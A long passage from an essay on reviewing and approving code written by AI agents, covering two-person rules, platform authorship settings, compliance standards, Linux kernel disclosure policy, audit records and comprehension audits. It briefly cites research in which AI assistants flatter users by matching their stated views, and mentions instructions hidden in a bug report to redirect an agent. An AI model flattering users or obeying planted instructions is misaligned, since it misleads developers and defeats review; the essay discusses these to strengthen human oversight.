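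Mirage and Intercom both consulted their auditors first. An auditor can confirm that a process meets a compliance standard, for instance that no one can push a risky change through alone, but this doesn't show that the AI reviewer catches bugs.

The people who set the policy can test it by having someone review a sample of the automated approvals, as Anthropic does. But small samples reveal little. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month on an AI's approval, and ten of them have a serious defect. If people review a random 5% of the changes and catch half the defects they see, they will find about one every four months. By then, about 40 defective changes will have merged. Sampling riskier changes more heavily would help, and planting known faults, as Anthropic's security team does, would show much sooner what the AI reviewer misses.

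## Is the person who directed the agent an author or an independent reviewer?

Many teams that let software approve some changes still want two people involved in the rest. They usually follow a two-person rule, which bars authors from approving their own changes. The author is obvious when a person wrote the code, but less so when an agent did. The developer who directed the agent might count as the author, because the change was her idea, or as a reviewer, because she first saw the code after the agent had written it.

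The rule has two purposes. A second person may catch mistakes the author missed, and an author who wants to slip in harmful code has to get it past somebody else. The first purpose requires a reviewer who thinks about the change differently from the author, and the second requires one the author doesn't control.

### One payment retry, two accounts

Suppose the online shop requires one approval for each change, and its platform checks only that the author and the approver use different accounts.

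If the agent has its own account and opens the pull request for the payment retry, the platform lists the agent as the author. The developer who directed it can then approve the change and merge it. The history shows an author and an approver, but one person set the task, judged the result and released it. If she forgot about lost confirmations when she wrote the prompt, no colleague has a chance to notice the omission. A dishonest developer could have the agent add code that copies card numbers to an outside server, then approve it herself.

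If she runs the agent on her laptop and opens the change from her own account, the platform lists her as the author and a colleague has to approve it. The prompt and the 240 lines could be identical in both cases.

In the Hacker News discussion *AI code review*, rbren, one of the makers of OpenHands, said that the open-source coding agent at first opened pull requests under its own name. Whoever had triggered the agent could therefore approve and merge its changes, and many other pull requests languished because nobody was pushing to get them merged. The team soon gave every pull request a human owner, while the individual commits still show the agent's work. Simon Willison argued in the same discussion that a developer who uses AI is "still the author", and that if a company requires a second person to review code, a second person should still review it.

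### What GitHub and GitLab do

When someone asks GitHub's own coding agent for a change, GitHub does not count that person's approval. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says this "ensures an independent review before merge". GitHub's pages are inconsistent about whether the requester can still click "Approve".

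Administrators can now let Copilot's own approval count. Where they do, the developer who directed the agent may be the only person who looks at the change. GitHub still expects a person to review and merge the agent's draft, but that person can be the same developer.

GitHub describes the restriction as applying to whoever asked for the pull request, but a reviewer can direct the agent too. If a peer comments on the payment retry, telling Copilot to wait longer between attempts, and then approves the result, she is partly approving her own idea. GitHub credits her in the commit history, which lists Copilot as the author of each commit and the person who requested that edit as co-author. The release notes GitHub generates now also list the developer who asked for the change "with" Copilot (GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026)).

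A team shouldn't assume that the same protection applies to agents from other companies. GitHub's general ban on self-approval compares accounts, as a reply in *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests* explains, so it doesn't detect when one person is behind both accounts.

When a developer starts one of GitLab's agents, GitLab treats her as the author. The agent makes the commits, but the merge request belongs to her. GitLab's *Composite identity* says that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system is "equivalent to writing the code yourself". The company's guide for its own engineers, also titled *Composite Identity*, gives the practical reason, which is that she could approve the change herself if the agent's account were the author.

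Git records both an author and a committer for each commit. For commits an agent writes, GitLab generally names the agent as the author and the developer as the committer. Projects can bar committers from approving, which would stop the developer from approving the change, but that setting is off by default.

GitLab's rule still has exceptions. According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, an author can override the ban on self-approval for a single merge request unless an administrator or the project has prevented this. Scheduled agents are another exception, because nobody starts each run and the agent's account is therefore both author and committer. If the payment retry had come from a nightly job that the developer set up, the authorship rule wouldn't stop her from approving it.

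### What formal standards require

Companies often adopt the two-person rule because a customer or auditor expects it. The standards behind those expectations differ in whether they require two people or only two accountable identities.

The most explicit is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for showing how far others can trust a piece of software. Its source code rules have four levels, and only the highest requires code review. At that level, SLSA's *Source* requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

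SLSA accepts a change if the uploader and the reviewer are two different trusted persons, or if two different reviewers are both trusted persons. If the directing developer uploads the payment retry, one colleague has to review it. If the agent uploads it, two people have to review it, and the directing developer can apparently be one of them. Two people take part in either case, so the team doesn't have to decide whether the directing developer is an author or a reviewer. Counting people also avoids the problem with accounts.

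SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* also describes the loophole in the first version of the payment retry. Someone who controls both a personal account and a robot account can effectively approve her own changes. The document suggests banning robots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule, such as Dependabot, which proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may have influence over its identity or codebase. A general coding agent fits this poorly, because whoever writes the prompt largely decides what it produces. Exempting the agent on the ground that a prompt isn't part of its codebase would reopen the loophole.

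Even SLSA's highest level doesn't guarantee careful review. SLSA lists several threats that it doesn't address, including two people who collude and a reviewer who approves without looking.

SOC 2 is a type of audit report on how a service company protects its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve software changes, among other steps. It doesn't specify who must write or approve the code.

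The separation of duties comes from the "points of focus", the guidance attached to the criteria. The AICPA revised these in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* summarises the new expectation as ensuring that nobody can approve or test their own work. EY (2022) noted that the criteria themselves didn't change, and the compliance company Drata says companies don't have to address every point of focus. So auditors will probably look for a second person, but strictly the criteria don't require one. Teams that use agents could find the testing part awkward. If the agent wrote both the payment retry and its tests, and the developer who directed it counts as the author, she has tested her own work.

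ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has separate controls for segregating duties and for managing changes. Randall, in *Someone still has to sign it*, argues that it doesn't matter under ISO 27001 or SOC 2 who typed the code, and that auditors want one named identity on the change and a different one on the approval. Randall thinks an agent would fail this test if it merged changes under a shared account with nobody answerable for them. This is the reading of a software developer, not an auditor, but it fits the wording of CC8.1.

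The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't mention code review, but companies often meet this requirement partly by stopping developers from approving their own changes to financial systems. GitLab lists the Act alongside SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among the frameworks that typically require this separation.

| Framework | What it asks for | Must the second party be a person? |
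|---|---|---|
| SLSA, highest source level | Two trusted persons agree to each change | Yes, unless the organisation exempts a trusted robot |
| SOC 2 | Approval of changes; optional guidance against approving or testing one's own work | Not stated |
| ISO 27001 | Segregated duties and managed changes | Not stated; Randall says a distinct, answerable identity |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Effective controls over financial reporting | Not stated; companies decide with their auditors |

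The last three could allow an automated approver if a person is accountable for it. They are much harder to reconcile with a developer approving work she directed an agent to do, because she would be accountable for both the change and its approval.

### From peer review to self-review

Detailed review may be moving to the developer who directs the agent, whatever the approval rules require. In *From Peer Review to Self-Review*, Greiler, who also co-wrote the 2015 Microsoft study of code ownership, describes how a developer now inspects the agent's code, questions it, asks for more tests and has the agent revise the result before a colleague sees the change. Greiler calls this self-review, even though the developer may not have written any of the code.

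Self-review has advantages. The developer already knows what the change is for and doesn't have to wait for a colleague. She can also ask an agent basic questions, or reject its suggestions repeatedly, without straining a working relationship. Greiler cites a study of 154 developers in which 77% reported interpersonal conflict during code review at least sometimes.

The team loses independence. If the developer misunderstands a requirement, the agent may build the wrong thing, write tests that confirm it and explain convincingly why it is right. A second agent may repeat the error if it reviews the code against the same description. Agents may also agree with what the developer seems to believe. Greiler cites research in which five AI assistants adjusted their answers to match users' stated views. That research dates from 2024, so current agents may do this less.

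The team also loses some of the knowledge that peer review spreads, and colleagues who never see the change can't point out unwritten constraints. For example, the payments lead knows about lost confirmations, but that helps only if somebody asks her.

### Does not writing the code give her enough distance?

One reply is that the directing developer isn't really reviewing her own work. People overlook errors in their own writing because they see what they meant to write, and she didn't write this code. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion finds reviewing easier than writing because it leaves more attention for the codebase. But another quotes the view that engineers review AI-written code less carefully than their own because they check their own code as they type. These are only impressions, but the payment retry suggests that each view could be right for different faults.

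Suppose the developer had told the agent to use the same idempotency key for every attempt, but the agent didn't. She would know what to look for and have no attachment to the faulty line. She might be more likely to notice the mistake than a peer who hadn't seen her instructions.

In the original example, though, she asked only for failed payments to be retried, and the code does that. Not having written the code doesn't help her see what's missing, because she and the agent share the same incomplete idea of the task.

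A peer can get the same idea from the change's description, especially if the agent wrote it. Greiler advises the directing developer to restate what a change should do, and what it must not alter, before relying on the agent's summary. Doing so seems just as useful for a peer. The payments lead could write down what a safe retry must do before she reads in the description that the change "retries failed payments".

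The directing developer can also ask the agent when its code would fail. Greiler cites 1984 experiments in which asking people to consider how their first judgment might be wrong reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. Asking "Does the retry work?" encourages the agent to say yes. The developer could instead ask what the code assumes has happened when the connection drops, and when that assumption would be false. This might expose the double charge even if she has never heard of an idempotency key.

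It's unclear how much independence a developer loses in practice by directing the agent. Greiler draws on research into general reasoning and simulated aviation tasks, and warns against applying the aviation results directly to software. The article cites no experiment in which developers who directed an agent reviewed the same agent-written changes as their peers.

The answer is clearer for the rule's other purpose, stopping harmful code. Her distance from the code is no protection if she wants to do harm herself, but it can help if the harm comes from someone else, such as an outsider who hides instructions for the agent in a bug report. GitHub filters out some hidden text for this reason, and an honest developer who reads the agent's code is a further check.

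Under the two-person rule, the directing developer should count as an author. Greiler would have the developer do most of the detailed checking and peers then challenge the developer's assumptions and the main decisions, looking more closely when the risk is higher. This keeps a second person's view, which the Claude Code team often gives up because it wants at most one person involved in most changes.

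Greiler's division of work is better at catching honest mistakes than at stopping a dishonest developer. A peer discussing the design of the payment retry might well ask about lost confirmations. But a developer who had hidden one line that copies card numbers could answer every design question truthfully, and the peer would find the line only by reading the code.

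## Who takes responsibility for an agent-written change?

If the shop treats the developer who directed the agent as the author of the payment retry, that determines who may approve the change, but not what she is responsible for after the merge. Taking responsibility could mean certifying that she has the right to submit the code, answering questions about it, or fixing it when it fails. A rule can assign each of these duties to someone without ensuring that the person can carry it out.

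| Responsibility | What a rule can settle | What the person also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the right to submit | Whose name goes on the certificate | Some idea of where the code came from and which licence covers it |
| Answering questions | Whom to ask | Enough understanding to answer, or to check an agent's answer |
| Fixing it when it fails | Who has to act | Access to revert it, and the skill to repair it if a revert isn't enough |

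Certification is the easiest of the three responsibilities to assign, because she does it once and doesn't need to know how the code works. The other two may come up years later.

### What the Linux kernel requires of submitters

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* contains one of the more detailed policies. AI agents must not add a Signed-off-by trailer, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it meets the licensing requirements, add her own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

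The Certificate has four clauses. Anyone who signs off certifies at least one of the first three, along with the last:

- (a) she created the contribution at least partly herself, and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence indicated in the file;
- (b) it builds on earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, which gives her the right to submit it with modifications;
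- (c) another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave it to her directly, and she hasn't modified it;
- (d) she understands that the contribution and her sign-off are public, and that others may keep and redistribute the record indefinitely.

Clause (c) doesn't fit code from an agent, because an agent isn't a person and can't certify anything. If an agent wrote a whole driver, the submitter presumably relies on (a) and counts her instructions and edits as creating it in part. The policy doesn't specify how much she must contribute for that to be true. She also can't easily check whether the model reproduced someone else's code, and clause (a), unlike (b), doesn't limit her claim to the best of her knowledge.

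None of the clauses concerns quality, so a submitter could truthfully certify a patch with serious bugs. The duties to review the code and take full responsibility for it come from the AI policy, which doesn't define "full responsibility".

Under clause (c), a maintainer who passes a patch along certifies only that she got it from someone who had certified it, so a long chain of sign-offs is no more reliable than the first one. But the Linux kernel documentation requires every signer to use a known identity, so anyone with a question about the patch has a real person to ask.

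The policy also requires agents that find and fix bugs to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, say explicitly if they couldn't build or test the fix, and leave the result for a person to review. An agent "must never send anything itself", so a person has to send the patch to the mailing list, though they could still do so without reading it. The policy gives no extra duties to the maintainer who accepts the patch.

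### How the kernel adopted and dropped Assisted-by

Disclosure was part of the Linux kernel's policy on AI tools from the start. At the 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of senior developers, Sasha Levin pushed for a written position on these tools. According to It's FOSS, the developers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that submitters should disclose the tools they used. Levin promised to write this down but didn't commit to enforcing it. Under the version that came with Linux 7.0, submitters should add a trailer naming the agent and the model, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus".

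On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM". Another developer thought how much of the work a model had done mattered more, and gave examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner replied that the project should drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel set its own. On 2 July, Jeff Layton's *remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026) proposed removing the requirement altogether. Layton argued that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody was clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman objected that the tag was already useful for many patches. Theodore Tso noted that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names weren't public.

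Three weeks later, Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, asked for comments on Brauner's shorter trailer. Corbet was nervous about applying the patch without a consensus, because setting such policy didn't seem to be Corbet's role. Corbet also asked whether the change would be enough to stop at least one maintainer from stripping the tags from patches. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]" instead. This would have helped reviewers more than the model's name, since they have different questions about code a model wrote than about tests it wrote for a person's code. The Linux kernel documentation adopted the plain form.

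The tag lasted only a few months before maintainers agreed to drop it at the summit in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changesets in the Linux 7.3 cycle carried it, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. The first figure counts patches rather than people, but the tag was clearly missing a lot of AI use. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it.

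Levin posted a patch to remove it the next day, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart argued that the kernel project still needed to set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds answered that the project wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using tools, and that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. But Pinchart was asking for disclosure, not a ban, so Torvalds didn't really answer his objection.

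The current policy has no section on attribution and no longer tells agents to add the tag. However, the kernel's separate guidance on generated content asks contributors to disclose code-generation tools, and Linuxiac reports that Levin's proposal left that guidance unchanged. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates the change. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, so that reviewers would see it but the changelog wouldn't include it.

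*Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on the personal blog LPAR, complains that when serious defects turn up, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a language model introduced them. That makes AI-written code harder to study, although a missing Assisted-by tag never showed that a person had written the patch. It matters less for responsibility, because Assisted-by identified a tool, and Signed-off-by still identifies a person.

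LPAR also fears that unmarked AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, on the grounds that AI-generated material gets no copyright protection there. This is a blogger's reading of unsettled law. The Certificate covers a different matter, which is whether the submitter may contribute the code.

### Other projects' rules

Many popular projects have no rule about AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. The human involved could be the submitter or a reviewer, so the last figure doesn't show who is responsible. But some policies that allow AI make the contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining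 the result. LLVM's ordinary review rules also leave a patch's developer responsible for it after the merge.

Two operating-system projects are stricter. It's FOSS reports that Gentoo banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD classes such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers before anyone adds it. NetBSD's rule gives the approver a larger role than most policies do, because the written approval records who let the code in. That approval doesn't necessarily mean the core developers have agreed to repair the code.

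It makes sense to hold the submitter responsible, since she chose the tool and knows what she asked it to do. But a duty to maintain the code is hard to enforce against someone who contributes once and leaves. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and others in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects and accounted for under 2% of the commits. Agents could increase that small share of commits by making one-off contributions easier.

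When a submitter disappears, the project's maintainers have to deal with her bugs, even if they didn't agree to that when they approved the change. A company can hold the developer who directed the agent responsible for the change while she works there, but it has the same problem once she leaves.

### What reviewers want from the submitter

Rahman and colleagues also asked reviewers what they expect. Their results appear to come from the same survey of 239 practitioners as the findings on trust in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Respondents didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. They were willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond automated tests. They also wanted a submitter who responded to questions and a clear owner for the code after the merge.

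If explanation, testing and ownership were missing, respondents said they were more likely to put the change off, pass it to someone else, inspect it like an audit, or reject it. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt", meaning work that the reviewer has to do because the submitter didn't. A correct change can still carry this debt. These answers are self-reported, and a busy reviewer may well approve an agent's change without asking who will own it.

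Respondents cared more about how a newcomer took part in the current review than about her profile. That seems sensible when an agent can produce a polished patch for anyone. A submitter's answer to a question about lost confirmations shows more than her past contributions do, provided she isn't just passing on the agent's answer.

Some reviewers have stopped doing this extra work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one kernel reviewer gave up the role because poor AI-written patches took too much time. A rule that makes the submitter fully responsible does little to help a reviewer who has to find out for herself that the submitter can't explain the patch.

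### Who owns the change inside a company?

In one essay, GitHub holds the developer who merges a change accountable for it. GitHub also tells developers there that they are responsible for code once they commit it, which includes understanding what the code does and making sure it fits the rest of the codebase. For the payment retry, the directing developer is responsible under both rules. If the payments lead had merged the change instead, the lead would be accountable under the first rule and the developer responsible under the second. The team would then need to decide whether the two share all the duties or divide them, for example by having the developer answer questions and the lead handle failures.

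The Claude Code team's rule is "You land it, you own it," and Wang says the team invests heavily in making mistakes easy to undo. New features start behind a flag, a switch that lets the team turn them off without another release. Anthropic's employees use them first, and then the team releases them gradually while the author and the on-call engineers watch. If something breaks, they can turn off the flag, revert the change or fix it. Wang thinks that whether a human read the code is an imprecise guide to what could go wrong with it.

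This makes ownership more practical, because the owner can act before she understands the fault. But a developer who merges five agent-written changes every working day owns about a hundred after a month. She can't watch them all closely, so she depends on automatic alerts and on-call engineers. If she is asleep when one of her changes fails, she is still the owner under the rule, but somebody else has to turn off the flag.

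### Can someone be responsible for code she doesn't understand?

Torvalds and GitHub both tie responsibility to understanding. If the owner can't explain a change, she can't judge whether an agent's answers about it are right or whether its fix will make things worse. Her name on the change then mostly shows whom to blame. Blame may encourage her to check more carefully next time, but it doesn't help a customer who was charged twice because of the change.

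An owner can instead commit to an outcome. The payments lead could promise that no customer will be out of pocket for more than a day. To keep that promise, she needs a way to detect double charges, a switch to turn off the retry, money for refunds, and someone who can repair the code, but she doesn't need to have read all 240 lines. Managers make this kind of promise about their teams' work all the time, and it is often more useful to customers than an assurance that somebody read the code.

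However, she has to know what to watch for. An alert on failed orders would miss the double charges. At ten a day and $50 each, customers would have overpaid by $10,500 after three weeks. If the lead had compared the payment service's charges with the shop's orders every night, she would have found the first ten the next morning. To think of that check, she would have to know that a charge can succeed without the shop receiving confirmation, and the same knowledge would have let her question the retry before the merge.

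Committing to an outcome also works only if the team can undo the harm. A refund mostly makes up for a double charge, but if a change publishes customers' addresses, turning it off doesn't make the addresses private again. For code like that, a promise to respond quickly is a poor substitute for making sure, before it goes live, that someone understands how it could fail.

The owner of a change can have someone else repair it. In October 2026, Torvalds posted ten patches for an old performance problem that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under Torvalds's direction. Torvalds ran the benchmarks. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations run. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had already worked on the problem.

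The episode shows that understanding a system in general isn't enough to catch every fault in an agent's code. It also shows that an owner can meet her duty by finding someone better placed to continue, which Torvalds could do because Shutsemau already knew the problem. It doesn't show that an owner doesn't need to understand the system, since few people understand the kernel as well as Torvalds.

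The claim that responsibility is empty without understanding therefore seems too strong if it means the owner must understand every line. She does need to know what failure would look like and to have someone available who can repair the code or judge an agent's repair. If the shop has nobody like that, it can still write the payments lead's name next to the retry, but she can promise only to turn the retry off and pay the refunds.

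## How can an approval record what was checked?

Later readers would learn more from the payments lead's name next to the retry if she also stated what she had checked. Some projects already ask reviewers for such statements, mostly about code that strangers wrote, and a team could do the same for an agent's changes.

### cargo-vet: naming what the audit was for

Rust programs usually depend on packages from outside the team. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool checks whether someone has audited each one. An auditor adds an entry to a file named audits.toml. According to Mozilla's *Recording Audits*, the entry gives her name and the criteria she applied. It also gives the version she audited in full, the two versions whose differences she audited, or the versions that violate the criteria.

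Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two standards. "Safe-to-run" means that developers can run the package on their own machines without harmful surprises, such as code that reads private files or mines cryptocurrency. "Safe-to-deploy" means that the package won't introduce a serious security vulnerability into software exposed to untrusted input. To approve a package as safe-to-deploy, the auditor must be able to reason fully about every use of powerful features and every "unsafe" block, where Rust's compiler doesn't guarantee that the code uses memory safely. The auditor doesn't have to review all of the package's logic.

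If the payment retry were a package, an auditor could probably certify it as safe-to-deploy even though it can charge customers twice, because that is a logic error and doesn't let an attacker in. A reader could look up the criteria and see that the auditor hadn't vouched for the logic, whereas they would have to guess what an LGTM covered.

Teams can also write their own criteria. Mozilla's *Audit Criteria* gives the example "crypto-reviewed", meaning that a designated expert has reviewed the package's cryptography for correctness. Fuchsia has criteria for the risks of unsafe code, which normally only its unsafe-code reviewers may certify. The online shop could define "retry-safe" as "every attempt at the same payment uses the same idempotency key". A reviewer who had to certify that would have looked for the line that generates the key. Someone would have to know about the danger to write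 the criterion, but that one person could protect every later change.

A later reader can check that every package has a suitable audit or a listed exemption. Google describes using cargo-vet to verify mechanically that a human has audited all its dependencies, but the tool can verify only that someone recorded an audit. Mozilla's *Curating Your Audit Set* says there is "no real way to check their work" when someone submits an audit. Mozilla therefore wants audits to come from known people whom the organisation would trust to decide alone whether to accept a stranger's patch.

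Auditors can make their work easier to check by adding notes. In an entry on the site Rust Digger, Alex Franchuk explains that a package skips some safety checks when it copies data, and reports manually verifying that the lengths stay within bounds. Unlike "looks good to me", this note describes a check that another Rust programmer could repeat.

### crev: separating reading from understanding

crev, another review system for Rust packages, has separate fields for thoroughness and understanding, each with a level from "none" to "high". A third field rates the package from "negative" to "strong". Thoroughness is mostly a matter of time. SkillsMP's *cargo-crev-review*, a copy of the project's instructions for AI reviewers, puts "high" at an hour or more per file for a person, "medium" at about 15 minutes and "low" at about two.

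The colleague who studied a script and spot-checked a dozen of its 900 edits could enter low thoroughness and high understanding. The new employee who read all the encryption code without understanding it could enter high thoroughness and low understanding. The rating partly covers correctness, but crev has no field for ownership.

Each review also contains a digest, a short code calculated from the package's contents, and the reviewer signs the whole record with a cryptographic key. A later reader can confirm that the holder of that key signed a review of exactly this code, but she needs another way to connect the key to a person, and she has to take the levels on trust.

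The levels also need to be read alongside what each reviewer examined. Suppose one reviewer skims a package, and another studies a two-line update to it and records "high" understanding. A reader who notices only the word "high" could think that somebody understood the whole package.

### Signed records from the review platform

A platform can record some facts without asking the reviewer. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about the steps that produce a piece of software. SLSA (2023) published sample records by in-toto's maintainers, including one for a human review. The review record contains the commit, the result "PASSED", a link to the review and the time. The sample test record also lists the configurations that passed, so a reader learns more about what the tests covered than about what the reviewer did.

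The current SLSA rules, which also contain the two-person requirement, mention a "code review" record but let each platform choose its format. The platform must create its evidence when the branch changes, not reconstruct it later. An organisation can add its own labels, beginning with ORG_SOURCE_, for controls that the platform enforces. The shop could create ORG_SOURCE_FAILURES_LISTED for changes where a reviewer has listed the ways the code could fail. The platform could make sure that a list exists, but not that it is good.

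autogov's *predicate* (2026) documents a more detailed record for GitHub. For each approver, it gives the account, the time, the commit she approved, whether the approval is stale, and whether the account is a bot. The strictest count leaves out the author, bots and stale approvals. If the tool can't gather all the evidence, it marks the record incomplete, and by default the change fails the check. The app described in gittuf's *GitHub app* stores GitHub approvals in the repository itself, so a team could keep them even if it moved to another platform.

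With a record like autogov's, the engineer investigating the double charge could confirm that both approvals applied to the merged version, but she couldn't tell what either approver had read.

| Record | What the reviewer fills in | What a later reader can verify | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| cargo-vet | Name, criteria, version, optional notes | That an entry covers this version, and what its criteria mean | That the auditor did the work |
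| crev | Thoroughness, understanding, rating, comment | Which key signed, and for exactly which code | The levels and the rating |
| in-toto's sample review | Only a result | The commit, the time and the signature | Everything about how she reviewed it |
| autogov | Nothing beyond her approval on GitHub | Which accounts approved which version | Everything about how she reviewed it |

### Labelling the AI's part

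The Linux kernel reserves the Reviewed-by tag for people, and SLSA treats people and robots as separate roles. These rules work well when only a person or only a tool reviewed the change. They are less helpful when a person approves after reading an AI tool's report, since she may have checked all of the report or none of it.

crev has a label for reviews that an AI model carried out or helped with. It names the model, optionally its version, and whether the review was "human-guided". The code defines "human-guided" as a person guiding the model in an interactive session. The instructions for AI reviewers tell the model to enter "false" even in such a session, and leave it to the user to change this after personally verifying the content. A reader who sees "true" therefore can't tell whether someone steered the review or checked its result, which is the same kind of ambiguity that LGTM has.

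The instructions are clearer about who signs. The agent prepares a draft and lists anything it didn't examine, and the person signs with her own key because her reputation is at stake. A better label would separately name the tool that reviewed the code, the findings a person checked, and the person who approved. A label based on accounts, like autogov's, probably wouldn't show that an agent had approved through a person's account.

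### Can a team prevent reflexive approval?

Yu and colleagues found that as reviewers gained experience, they approved agents' changes more often and commented less. The researchers suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of these changes, having a second person inspect the work of anyone with a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates alongside data on later defects. They didn't test any of these measures.

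Rotating reviewers could interrupt a habit, but it might replace the payments lead with someone who doesn't know what an idempotency key is. Rotating among people who know the area seems safer, if the team has enough of them.

Long runs of approvals are weak evidence of carelessness when agents write good code. If 95% of an agent's changes are sound, a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. A careless reviewer could also break up a run by requesting a trivial change, such as a new variable name. But rechecking a few changes from each run would at least show whether the reviewer had missed anything in them.

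Showing reviewers their own trends takes little effort, and the defect data could help separate habit from justified trust. But one reviewer will usually have too few failures to tell the two apart. If two of her last 100 approved changes caused problems, a third could easily be chance.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a "contribution", a piece of work with one purpose that may include hundreds of commits. They would study it without telling the people responsible, then call those people to a meeting at short notice.

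The contributors may use software to find and display their work, but they have to answer without AI help. Each important aspect needs at least one contributor who can explain it. The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. If it fails, the organisation must pause the release of any system that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release software. The contributors can appeal, and managers may not punish individuals for a poor result.

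Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example in which agents wrote about 70% of a program for running AI experiments. The program ranks the results and passes the best model on to other teams. The tests passed and people reviewed every pull request. The team lead explains the design well and tells the auditors that the ranking excludes any run that stops early. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it replaces such a run's missing scores with typical ones, so the run could outrank runs that finished. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. The auditors uncovered the fault only by asking follow-up questions.

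A pass doesn't mean the work is correct. In a second invented case, an engineer's analysis is flawed but the team passes because the engineer knows what went wrong and can reason about it.

### How many audits are enough?

Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors choose n contributions at random and the failures are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

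1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share that would fail (f) | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

If people couldn't explain 25% of their work, 17 audits per quarter would almost certainly find at least one failure, but a rarer problem takes many more. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, f is effectively halved, and finding a failure when the true rate is 10% takes 90 audits instead of 44. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing suspicious contributions, but then the formula no longer applies.

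Bodkin and colleagues designed the scheme for the leading AI companies, and it is still only a proposal. They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' onboarding. At that rate of roughly 45 auditor hours per audit, 90 audits would take about 4,100 hours. Few companies would spend that much time on ordinary software, and Bodkin and colleagues leave a version for such software to future research.

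On a much smaller scale, the online shop could have an engineer who knows payments pick a recent change to payments/ at random each month and question the people responsible for half an hour. If they couldn't explain one in four such changes, and she always noticed, she would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of those within a year.

People might also rehearse their answers. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by giving short notice, asking follow-up questions, and asking contributors to disclose anything they learned after finishing the work. These precautions suit a large system better than the payment retry, since a good programmer could learn its 240 lines in an afternoon. It helps if the prospect of an audit leads people to study their changes before merging. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked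 more and relied less on automation. But if people study after the notice arrives, their answers show only that they can understand the code now.

An honest approver might understand a change in March and forget it by June. The auditors are supposed to judge what people understood when they did the work, and they may count missing documentation against a team. A note written at the time of approval would help both the approver and the auditors.

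### An approval record for the payment retry

A fuller version of the payments lead's note about what she checked might look like this:

```
Version:        the one merged, commit 7c1e0d2
Approver:       payments lead, a person, as owner of payments/
Read:           every edited line in payments/; nothing in shared/http/
Can explain:    when the code retries and when it gives up
Can't explain:  how each attempt gets its idempotency key
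Checks run:     the test suite, against a stand-in for the payment service
Not checked:    a charge that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost
AI help:        an agent's summary of shared/http/, which I didn't verify
Maintainer:     the payments team; I answer questions and can turn it off
```

The platform could fill in the version and the test results, which would make them more reliable and save the reviewer time. Later readers have to trust her about what she read. They can check what she says she can explain by asking her about it, and they can hold her to what she wrote about maintenance.

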